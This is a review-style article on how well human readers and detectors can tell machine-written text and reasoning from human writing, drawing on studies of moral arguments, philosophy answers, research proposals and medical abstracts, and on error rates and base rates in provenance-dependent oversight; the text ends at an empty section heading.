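# Can human overseers tell model-generated reasoning from human reasoning?

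## What readers are asked to judge, and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a written request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used these models to write school essays, referee reports, mathematical proofs, job applications and forum comments, often under their own names. Teachers, journal editors, forum moderators and others who check these texts may need to know their provenance, that is, whether they came from a person, a model or both. Usually they have only the finished text to go on.

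How well people can tell machine-written text from human writing depends on who is reading, what kind of text it is, whether anyone has warned them that a machine may be involved, and whether someone has reworded the text. Most readers do little better than guessing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. That count slightly understates how well readers did, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of readers in each study, and some studies had very few. For example, two raters who spotted 97% and 99% of the machine-written application statements do not count as better than chance. Still, average accuracy across the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts was only 58%.

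A warning seems to help a great deal. In an experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood that Ramos includes, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know, though the experiment had only 21 participants. Practice helps too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) contrasts the 50–52% accuracy of 4,600 participants in six experiments with the high accuracy of annotators who use language models for writing every day. Rewording makes detection harder, at least for detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a finished text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested two detectors that caught 91% and 94% of the texts a model had written from scratch, but only 31% and 15% of human texts that a model had reworded.

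Readers mostly judge reasoning written for others to read, such as a proof, a moral argument, or the case for rejecting a paper. Whether the steps a model writes reflect its internal computation is a separate question.

### Why machine prose has recognisable habits

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later stages, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B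 Base continuing half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain in text that reads like part of a web page.

Later training turns the language model into a helpful assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers first train the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. Either way, the model learns to do more of whatever the raters like.

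In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues split thousands of human texts into two chunks of about 500 words. They gave several models the first chunk and asked for a continuation in the same style. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the rate in the human continuations, and it used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed close to human rates, but the assistant versions did not.

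Detectors pick up the same difference. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their assistant versions the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' text and 9.2% of the base models'. Pangram may simply have learned what assistants sound like, but that would not affect the grammatical counts by Reinhart and colleagues, which were made without a detector.

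By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared 24 features of style in four pairs of base and assistant models and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. Mahapatra suggests that much of the "AI voice" comes from genre, because people mostly ask assistants for explanations, and explanatory writing is full of headings and lists. This is probably partly right. But in one pair, the average overuse of these features rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate without reaching significance, so the test could miss large differences. Genre also cannot explain a gap that appears when the base and assistant versions of a model continue the same passage.

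Later training does not push every model the same way. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that it removed em dashes from a Llama model, while OpenAI's models ended up with 14 per thousand words. The Llama change was small, since the base model had produced only four dashes in total. OpenAI offers a clearer case because it could trace the cause. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that staff training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses that did not use the personality. A reader who has learned one company's tics may therefore miss another's, or keep looking for tics that the first company has since trained away.

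Newer assistants' writing is also less varied, which may make it easier to recognize. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared news paragraphs by older base models and newer assistants. The newer assistants used a narrower range of grammar and word types, while the range in the *New York Times* hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

### Prose and ideas

These habits concern wording, which is only part of what an author contributes. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defines a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims, the reasons and their order, and its prose as the words used to say it. Either can come from a person or a machine.

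The ideas and the prose in a referee's report on a scientific paper can each come from a person or a model. A referee who notices that the experiment has no control group, and says so in her own words, supplies both. If she jots down "no control group" and has a model turn the note into a paragraph, the ideas are hers and the prose is the model's. If she asks a model what is wrong with the paper and writes up its answer herself, the ideas are the model's and the prose is hers. If she uploads the paper and pastes in the model's output, the model supplies both.

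If a referee has a model write up one of their own objections, and puts an objection the model came up with into their own words, a reader who judges by wording will tend to flag the first as model-generated and miss the second. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests that separate ideas from wording.

Real documents are harder to classify than these four cases. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a text may pass between a person and a model many times, and that a label of "human" or "AI" reduces that history to one bit. People draw the line between the two labels in different places. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has been through a model as machine prose, even where the model changed about 2% of the words. Pangram's makers apply the label only past a certain amount of editing. Flagging the same lightly edited essay as AI can therefore be correct under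 the first definition and a false positive under the second, which matters when comparing the accuracy that two tools advertise.

### Error rates

Suppose we have settled which texts count as machine-written and which as human-written. A reader or detector "flags" a text by judging it machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts flagged.

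Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. It means little unless compared with chance, the score expected from guessing. With two possible answers and equal numbers of each kind of text, chance is 50%. One classifier that Reinhart and colleagues built had to choose among seven sources, one human and six machine, so chance was 14% and its 66% accuracy was a strong result. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. If 1% of the texts are machine-written, someone who always answers "human" scores 99%.

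Many detectors return a score, and their users pick the cut-off above which a text counts as flagged. To compare detectors without fixing a cut-off, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the cut-off moves). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, with ties counting half:

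$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{machine}} > s_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{machine}} = s_{\text{human}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how useful they are to an overseer. For example, one detector might score half of all machine texts above every human text but do no better than chance at telling the other half from human writing. Another might score half of all human texts below every machine text but do no better than chance at telling the other half from machine writing. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. But if the overseer will tolerate wrongly flagging only 1% of human authors, the first catches about half of the machine texts and the second catches 2%. For this reason, Perrone and Romano put most weight on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

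Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, and there is a floor under the two together. Schnell asks what a perfect judge could do, one who knows exactly how probable each possible text $x$ is as human writing, $P_H(x)$, and as machine writing, $P_A(x)$. If half of all texts come from each source, the best policy is to pick whichever probability is larger. That judge still errs at a rate of

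$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}$$

The sum measures how much the two kinds of writing overlap. If the overlap is one fifth, the lowest error rate any judge or detector can achieve is 10%. That limit might fall with better evidence, such as a longer text, a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern added when the model generates the text), or a chance to question the author.

### What a flag is worth

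An overseer looking at a flagged text needs to know how often flagged texts are machine-written, rather than how often machine-written texts get flagged. That depends on the base rate, the share of all texts under review that are machine-written. Suppose a reader catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 500 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, about 95% of the texts this reader flags will be machine-written. If only 20 are, the figure falls to about 27%.

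| | 20% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written texts | 200 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 9 |
| Human-written texts | 800 | 990 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | about 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 of 220 (82%) | about 9 of 58 (15%) |

The reader has the same skill in both columns. Overall accuracy is even slightly higher in the right-hand one, 95% against 94%, although most of the people whom the reader flags there are innocent. In general, for a base rate $b$, a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share of flags that are right is

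$$\frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F}$$

When machine texts are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, $F$. If 1% of texts are machine-generated, this reader would have to cut $F$ from 5% to 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

Some software now does better than that. Desai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, on 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, and it flagged one as machine-written. It caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. At those rates, about 99% of flags would be correct even if only 1% of texts were machine-written. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, and nobody can be sure how many of those flags were mistakes. If all of them were, the share of correct flags would drop to about two thirds at the same 1% base rate.

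Error rates also don't transfer well from one setting to another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures the two kinds of error on different data, because false positives depend on the kind of human text and misses depend on which model wrote the machine text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran a range of detectors over the same academic writing from before ChatGPT and got false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. False positives are fairly easy to measure on texts from before ChatGPT, but misses are harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on applications from that period but could not estimate misses on later ones, because nobody knew which applicants had used a model. Most institutions have the same problem, and few know their base rate of model use either.

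### Oversight that depends on provenance

Many checks work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. For example, an overseer can check a proof line by line without knowing who wrote it. Provenance-dependent oversight is any check that works only if the overseer knows whether the author is a person or a model.

An exam answer is the plainest example, because the examiner reads an essay on the causes of the First World War for evidence that the student can write one. The evidence matters because students can produce good work without learning. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in which unguided access to AI raised scores in mathematics practice but lowered them on an unaided exam.

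A flag is a poor basis for acting on that worry. Schnell lists the steps between a flag and a penalty: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and doing so broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a student who used a permitted grammar tool may meet the third condition but not the fourth. Universities seem to recognise the problem. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, weighted towards Britain, 23 take a position on detection; 16 of those reject detectors and one requires them. Ansari favours deciding what an assessment should establish about a student and then designing it to provide that evidence, using supervised work or an oral exam where unaided ability matters.

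Peer review is a harder case. The editor wants a specialist's judgment of a manuscript, but a model can write a plausible report on a paper that no specialist has opened. Ansari finds the proposal that editors should judge a review by its quality, regardless of how much of it a human typed, plausible but under-examined. One difficulty is that an editor who could reliably judge the review's quality without help would have less need for a referee.

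The quality of a forum comment may be no guide to whether a moderator should remove it. A comment carries weight partly because somebody holds the view it expresses. If one operator posts 500 comments under 500 names, each may be civil, relevant and well argued, and a moderator who reads them one at a time for quality will find nothing to remove.

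## Moral arguments: can ordinary readers tell the source?

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads moral discourse from a person and from a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. They noticed that a machine could fail this test by giving conspicuously better answers than the person, so they added a comparative version in which the judge decides only whose answers are morally better. The machine passes this version if its answers are at least as good as the person's.

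Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They recruited 299 US adults, chosen to mirror the population, and analysed the answers of 286. Few of these people used chatbots much. Each read the same ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or was not wrong. Five of the actions did serious harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other.

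In the first round, nobody told participants that a computer was involved. For each pair of passages, they said which one they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. They favored GPT-4 on seven of the ten questions, but only mildly. The median participant picked GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more pairs than they picked the student. The margin was two pairs for agreement and one for virtue and trustworthiness. There was no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. When Aharoni and colleagues then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested a machine, and more than half said undergraduates.

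In the second round, participants learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and had to pick out which one. About 71% of the guesses were right, although the researchers had predicted that participants would do no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a pair about setting a fire to 82% for a pair about trying on a shirt in a shop. Four in five participants got more than half of their pairs right.

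Participants may have identified GPT-4's passages by their quality. Having noticed that one passage in a pair was better reasoned, they could then have guessed that it was the computer's when they learned that a computer had written one of the two. They rated quality before learning this, so knowledge of the source cannot have influenced the ratings. But Aharoni and colleagues did not report whether people who preferred GPT-4's passage in a given pair were also more likely to identify it there. One of their comparisons suggests that quality was not the main clue. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention, yet participants identified it slightly less often for harmful acts (70% of the time, against 73%).

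When asked afterwards how the passages differed, 70% of participants ticked word choice and 70% ticked length. These answers are weak evidence because people are often wrong about why they made a judgment, but they raise the possibility that style also explains the high ratings.

### Whether style made the answers seem better

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues for that explanation. It is quite plausible given the original design, which removed only some of the differences between the passages. Aharoni and colleagues corrected grammar, cut phrases like "In my opinion", limited GPT-4 to 600 characters and varied the line spacing to make differences in length less obvious. GPT-4's passages were still a quarter longer on average, at 405 characters against the students' 324.

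The researchers did nothing to match vocabulary. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 wrote of "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both passages object to what the robber did to his victim, but GPT-4's sounds like somebody who has studied ethics, and its appeal to rights adds a further reason. The dispute is hard to settle with these texts because a reader who rates GPT-4's answer as more intelligent may be responding to the word "autonomy" or to the idea of autonomy.

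The human passages came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. Two raters chose the best ones, partly by how much they agreed with them, while the study always used GPT-4's first answer. That selection favoured the humans, but they were still undergraduates who had been asked for a few sentences. The study also used only ten pairs of texts, so a few unusually good or bad passages could shift the average.

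Comparing models with experts instead of students did not reverse the result. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from a professional ethics columnist, and readers rated the model's advice at least as highly. Scientific American describes another study that found no significant difference in perceived value between GPT-4's advice and that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". So the students' inexperience is unlikely to be the whole reason GPT-4 did well.

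Comparing a model with a professional columnist does not remove the problem of style, because the two also write differently. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot that partly addressed this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before asking it for advice on dilemmas from his column. A cleaner test would have readers rate the same set of reasons written in several styles.

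### Judging one answer at a time

Participants in the GPT-4 experiment saw two answers to the same question side by side and knew that a machine had written exactly one of them. Moderators and editors lack this advantage. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used a more realistic task and many more texts.

The researchers began with 60 scenarios that psychologists have used for two decades. Some have no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others are "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas, the reader has to do the harm directly, for example by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people gave a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario and a written justification. The researchers also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two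 OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and the later text-davinci-003. They discarded answers without a clear verdict, then combined each model's answers with the human ones to make two sets of about 3,500 responses each.

A new group of 230 participants each saw about 45 responses, one at a time. About half the responses came from AI and the rest from people, and participants knew that both were included. For each response, they said whether a person or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. They earned five cents each time they identified the source correctly.

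Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with text-davinci-002 and 71% with text-davinci-003. The newer model was easier to spot, apparently because it was wordier and more repetitive. With text-davinci-003, participants also did better on moral scenarios than on trivial ones.

GPT-4's readers scored 71% on pairs, which matches the higher of these figures but reflects less skill, because choosing the more machine-like of two texts is easier than classifying one text alone. The share of pairs a reader gets right corresponds to AUROC, the measure that compares a random machine text with a random human one. If readers' impressions of the two kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, 71% on pairs amounts to about 65% on single texts, which is close to the result for text-davinci-002.

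Neither figure would be much use to a forum moderator. Suppose a reader is right 71% of the time on both human and machine comments, and one comment in five is machine-written. Only about 38% of the comments this reader flags as machine-written will be.

All of these models are old. Garcia and colleagues collected their participants' judgments in early 2024 and describe the results as a snapshot of one generation of models. Accuracy may be quite different for current models, but how readers arrive at their guesses probably changes more slowly.

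### What readers went by

Participants tended to attribute an answer to a person if it was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. All three features did distinguish the human answers from the models' answers, so relying on them was sensible. But the brevity and typing errors may be due more to the experiment than to how people usually write. Anyone asked to justify 60 verdicts in a row will probably write briefly and make mistakes, while someone writing to persuade strangers on a forum may do neither.

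Garcia and colleagues tested how much these cues mattered by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the text-davinci-002 answers. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters, occasionally misspell a word, and imitate the phrasing of three human examples. GPT-3.5 misspelled too many words, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of the misspellings to match the human rate. In a new group of 77 participants, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

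Length no longer influenced participants' guesses, since the human and rewritten answers were now about equally long. Typos were also equally common in human and machine answers, but participants still took them as a sign of a human writer, though less strongly than before. Anyone who wants to pass machine text off as human can easily exploit this by adding typos.

The first person is a less stable cue. It still helped readers after the rewriting, because the researchers had not tried to match it. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a study of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, gives some independent support, since phrases such as "I think" are common in the speakers' real answers and rare in a model's imitations of them. But in the earlier experiment, where the prompt asked for an opinion, GPT-4 opened almost every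 answer with a phrase like "In my opinion", so Aharoni and colleagues deleted such phrases. A change in the question can therefore mislead readers who treat the first person as a sign of human writing, even if no one means to deceive them.

Vocabulary also affected participants' guesses. Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the guesses from the words in each answer, then measured how much each word contributed. "Appropriate" strongly predicted a guess of AI. It was a correct cue, because the scenarios asked whether an action was appropriate and the models tended to repeat the question. "Additionally" and "reason", which belong to formal argument, also predicted a guess of AI and were also correct cues.

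### A stereotype of how machines reason

In the rewritten answers, participants took words about weighing lives against each other, such as "save", "sacrificing" and "killing", as signs of AI. This fits a familiar view of machines as utilitarians that approve whatever produces the best total outcome, even if it requires killing someone.

The picture did not match these models' verdicts. Neither model approved more often than the human respondents of sacrificing one person to save several, and text-davinci-003 approved less often in the personal dilemmas. The vocabulary was still a useful clue, because the models did use it more. A model can write at length about the lives at stake and still not approve of the sacrifice. Readers who relied on the vocabulary could therefore identify the source correctly while being wrong about how the machine reasons.

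The stereotype fits some models better than others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two later OpenAI models answered the runaway-trolley problem and its footbridge variant, with 1,000 requests for each.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Would pull the lever to divert the trolley | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Would push the man off the footbridge | 0% | 40.1% |

Readers who expect cold calculation from a machine would be roughly right about o1-mini but badly wrong about GPT-4o, though the same company made both.

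The same stereotype may also have appeared in the GPT-4 experiment. Before participants knew about the computer, they rated its passages as more rational than the students' but not reliably different in emotion. Once they knew, 58% said the passages differed in how emotional they were, and in written comments 68% described the computer's passages at least once as more rational or less emotional. Aharoni and colleagues coded rationality and emotion as a single theme, so some of those comments may have concerned only rationality, which participants had already noticed. Still, it looks as though some participants saw the coldness they expected of a machine only after learning that one was involved.

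Because of these expectations, readers may mistake some human writers for machines. Utilitarian philosophers, for example, often argue in numbered steps, say "additionally" and count the lives saved, as readers expect a machine to do.

### Belief about the source and agreement with the argument

Garcia and colleagues compared how much participants agreed with answers, first by who had written them and then by who participants thought had written them.

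| | No moral stakes | Impersonal dilemmas | Personal dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true source | More agreement with people | No clear difference | More agreement with the models |
| By believed source | More agreement with "people" | More agreement with "people" | More agreement with "people" |

In the hardest dilemmas, participants agreed more with what the models had written, and also with what they believed humans had written. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people value machine-written moral arguments but don't give machines credit for them. They attribute this to favouritism towards one's own group, which psychologists can produce just by sorting people into categories.

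In personal dilemmas, the preference for the model's answers was clear only with text-davinci-003. The lower agreement with answers attributed to AI was clear only with text-davinci-002, and nearly absent with text-davinci-003. The paradox therefore appears when the two sets are pooled, but neither set clearly shows both halves of it. The simpler finding that people agree less with answers they attribute to AI holds up better, and it persisted after the rewriting. This effect was strongest where nothing moral was at stake, which is somewhat at odds with Garcia and colleagues' suggestion that moral subjects amplify the bias.

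The rewriting also bears on the dispute about style. After GPT-3.5 made the model's answers short and plain, participants no longer preferred them to human answers in personal dilemmas, as one would expect if the preference had come from polish. But the preference for the original text-davinci-002 answers was not statistically clear, so there was little to remove. Cutting a justification to 120 characters can also remove reasons along with style. On the other side of the dispute, length and typos had no detectable effect on agreement in any version of the experiment, even where they strongly affected guesses about the source. Superficial polish thus seems to matter more for whether readers suspect a machine than for whether they accept its argument. GPT-4's more formal vocabulary could still have affected its ratings for virtue and intelligence, which these participants did not give.

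The larger problem is that Garcia and colleagues recorded what participants believed about each answer's source but did not assign those beliefs, so cause and effect are unclear. If people agree less with answers they think are AI-generated, the belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have disliked the answer first and concluded that no human would say it. Some feature of the text may also have produced both reactions. Words such as "lives" and "deaths" predicted disagreement and, in the rewritten set, similar words also predicted a guess of AI. This evidence is ambiguous, because such words appear mostly in personal dilemmas, where people tend to reject the proposed sacrifice whoever argues for it.

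To separate these explanations, researchers have to give readers the same text and tell them, at random, that a person or a machine wrote it. Experiments of this kind on subjects other than morality suggest that belief about the source has its own effect. Garcia and colleagues cite work on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which readers who did not know the source rated AI writing higher than human writing. Disclosing the source narrowed the gap by raising ratings of the human work, while ratings of the AI work stayed the same. This looks more like a bonus for people than a penalty for machines. Either would produce the same gap in agreement, but with a bonus, AI text passed off as human would benefit even among readers who have nothing against AI.

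Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, looked for a similar effect on judgments of logic. They showed 129 students two passages on the same topic, one by a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu and one by a student. About nine in ten identified the chatbot's, but most of them rated the human passage higher for logic. In a follow-up survey, the researchers report that people with a better opinion of AI's reasoning gave the chatbot's passage relatively better marks. This is weak evidence because the study used only one pair of texts, participants gave their opinions of AI after marking the passages, and the paper's table of averages shows the opposite of the pattern described in its text. Students who preferred the chatbot's passage praised it for citing research, which the chatbot had made up.

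The direction of causation matters for forum moderators. If believing that a comment is machine-written makes people less likely to agree with it, a moderator who suspects a comment will judge its argument too harshly. If disagreeing with a comment makes people more likely to think a machine wrote it, moderators will suspect the comments they already reject, and the people they wrongly flag will tend to be those whose moral views they find repellent. The evidence so far is compatible with both effects occurring at once.

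## Specialists judging philosophy, proofs, proposals and abstracts

The readers who judged moral arguments had no special training in ethics. Specialists can also draw on their knowledge of the subject. A philosopher may notice an argument that a colleague would never make, and a physicist may notice a research plan that could not work. Such knowledge sometimes helps, but specialists rarely recognize machine-written text when they have no particular reason to suspect that a machine wrote it.

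### A model trained on one philosopher

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested people who knew one author's work very well. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten questions, such as what a self is and whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett wrote one answer to each question, between 40 and 122 words long. The researchers collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short and trimmed long ones, but did not select any for quality.

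Twenty-five experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work, saw the five answers to each question and tried to pick his. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% or more that the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, though only 18% of them had read that much Dennett. People recruited online, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class, scored 24%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Some background in philosophy therefore seems to have helped a lot, while any further benefit from deep knowledge of Dennett was too small to detect with 25 experts.

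The experts chose among five answers, so their 51% compares with 20% for guessing. If readers' impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the same skill would give about 77% when choosing between two texts and 70% when judging one text at a time. The 77% is slightly higher than the 71% that ordinary readers scored on pairs with GPT-4's moral arguments. The experts' task was also harder in one respect, because GPT-3 was a base model trained on Dennett's own prose and its answers lacked the stylistic features that make an assistant's writing recognisable.

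The experts' knowledge helped them on some questions. They easily rejected an answer that called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe", rating it 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett. The online participants, who rated its resemblance to a real philosopher, gave it 3.6. Some of the experts' success came from a more trivial clue, Dennett's use of first names. They did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers (80%) and Jerry Fodor (76%), whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model never called by their first names.

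On other questions, knowing Dennett's work misled the experts. Asked about robots with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, and that the old-fashioned way to make such a robot is to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer, while eleven chose the model's claim that some existing robots already have beliefs, which sounded closer to Dennett's early work. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did regard chess computers as agents of a very limited kind. On free will, more experts chose an answer that opened with a textbook discussion of different types of freedom than chose Dennett's own. The experts were comparing each answer with what they expected Dennett to say, and the model, which was trained on his collected works, sometimes matched those expectations better than his own answers did.

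### Specialists who knew to look

Three studies used newer models and had people judge whether a person or a machine had written each text. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) used one-page research proposals. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of urology papers. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) used the introductions to linguistics papers.

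| | Judges | Machine texts | Human texts | Machine texts flagged | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 24 | 8 | 79% | 28% |
| Abstracts (Hack and colleagues) | 8 | 45 | 15 | 49% | 38% |
| Introductions (Sadallah and colleagues) | 1 | 60 | 60 | 90% | 10% |

For each of eight physics projects, a researcher who had worked on the topic wrote a proposal, and three assistants from mid-2025 (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. The four judges were faculty members or senior postdocs, and all were co-authors of the paper. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The panel was right about 77% of the time, but always answering "AI" would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the proposals were machine-written. The panel still showed real skill, since it flagged machine proposals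 as AI far more often than human ones.

Before the judging, the researchers had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human proposals so that typing mistakes would not give them away. The corrected proposals contain machine prose under the definition Desai and colleagues use. Some of the panel's false positives may therefore have been reactions to wording that came from a model.

The judges' comments suggest that they often noticed the right features but used them poorly. They suspected plans that looked too clean, cited nobody, or set out timelines in round numbers, and they trusted plans with specific citations or informal jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". But one judge would often read a feature as a sign of a human author while another read it as a sign of AI, and one guessed "AI" for a proposal after having "already selected two humans". Two leading models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8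 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, classified all 32 proposals correctly and gave many of the same reasons as the judges. The proposals therefore evidently contained enough information to tell them apart, at least for a reader who weighed it consistently. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified only 67% of the machine proposals, fewer than the human panel did.

The urologists did much worse. Hack and colleagues took 15 published studies and had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) each write a new abstract for every paper from its text. Seven of the eight judges were residents, doctors still training in the specialty. They flagged 49% of the machine abstracts and 38% of the human ones as machine-written, so a flag was only weak evidence that a model had written the abstract. They flagged 40% of Claude's abstracts, almost the same rate as for the human ones. They caught GPT-5.5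 most often, at 57%, perhaps because its abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the other writers' abstracts.

The difference between the two panels is probably partly due to the task. A model planning a physics project has to choose methods, tools and a schedule, and a physicist can recognise a poor choice. A model summarising a finished urology study is given the real results, so a urologist has few substantive mistakes to find. The urology judges said they relied on vagueness and a lack of clinical detail to identify model text, but a good summary of a real study can avoid both.

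The urologists could also answer "unsure", but they did so in only 14 of 480 judgments, and one person accounted for nine of those. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy. When they rated it four out of five, they were right half the time. They agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so a second opinion would have helped an editor little. Hack and colleagues also describe a similar study in which 20 ear, nose and throat clinicians were right 45% of the time. Unlike the urologists, those clinicians more often mistook human abstracts for machine ones. Both studies used recent publications, so a model may have edited some of the human abstracts.

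The best result came from one student, who correctly classified 54 of the 60 original introductions and 54 of the 60 that Claude had written for the same papers. Unlike the other judges, this student had first read a summary of how human and machine introductions tend to differ. Sadallah and colleagues had already found such differences by comparing 76 published introductions with 608 machine versions by four models. They used a standard scheme of three moves, in which the author establishes a field of research, identifies a gap in it, and presents the new study as filling that gap. They found that 28% of the human introductions omitted a whole move, while the models usually included all three. About a third of the human authors opened directly with earlier research, which the models almost never did.

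The student cited the structure of the argument in 118 of the 120 judgments and writing style in only 15. The results support the student's account of relying on structure. Claude's instructions for half of its introductions included the three-move scheme, which made it follow the standard order more rigidly. The student caught all 30 of those and 24 of the other 30. This suggests that readers can learn to recognise how a model orders its ideas as well as how it words them. It is weak evidence about specialists in general, because the student was one reader judging one model's work and had learned patterns taken from the same set of papers. Knowing how models argue helped the student, and a linguist does not automatically have that knowledge.

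The urologists' result is more typical. In the review by Ramos, 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length manuscripts in their field, and 17 members of medical school admissions committees correctly classified 56% of personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers did slightly better with academic German, recognising 57% of the machine excerpts and 64% of the human ones. Higher scores came from very small panels. Five medical professionals reached 78% on radiology reports, and two poets both identified a machine-written poem.

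Seven of the text studies in that review had eight judges or fewer. Small panels make it hard to say what specialists as a group can do, however many texts each judge reads. The four physicists averaged 76% across the two kinds of proposal. Ramos's method for margins of error, which counts only judges, gives a range of about 30% to 96% for the true rate. That range is too wide, since each physicist made 32 judgments. But their individual scores ran from 59% to 88%, so four other physicists could easily have had a noticeably different average.

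### Markers who were not looking

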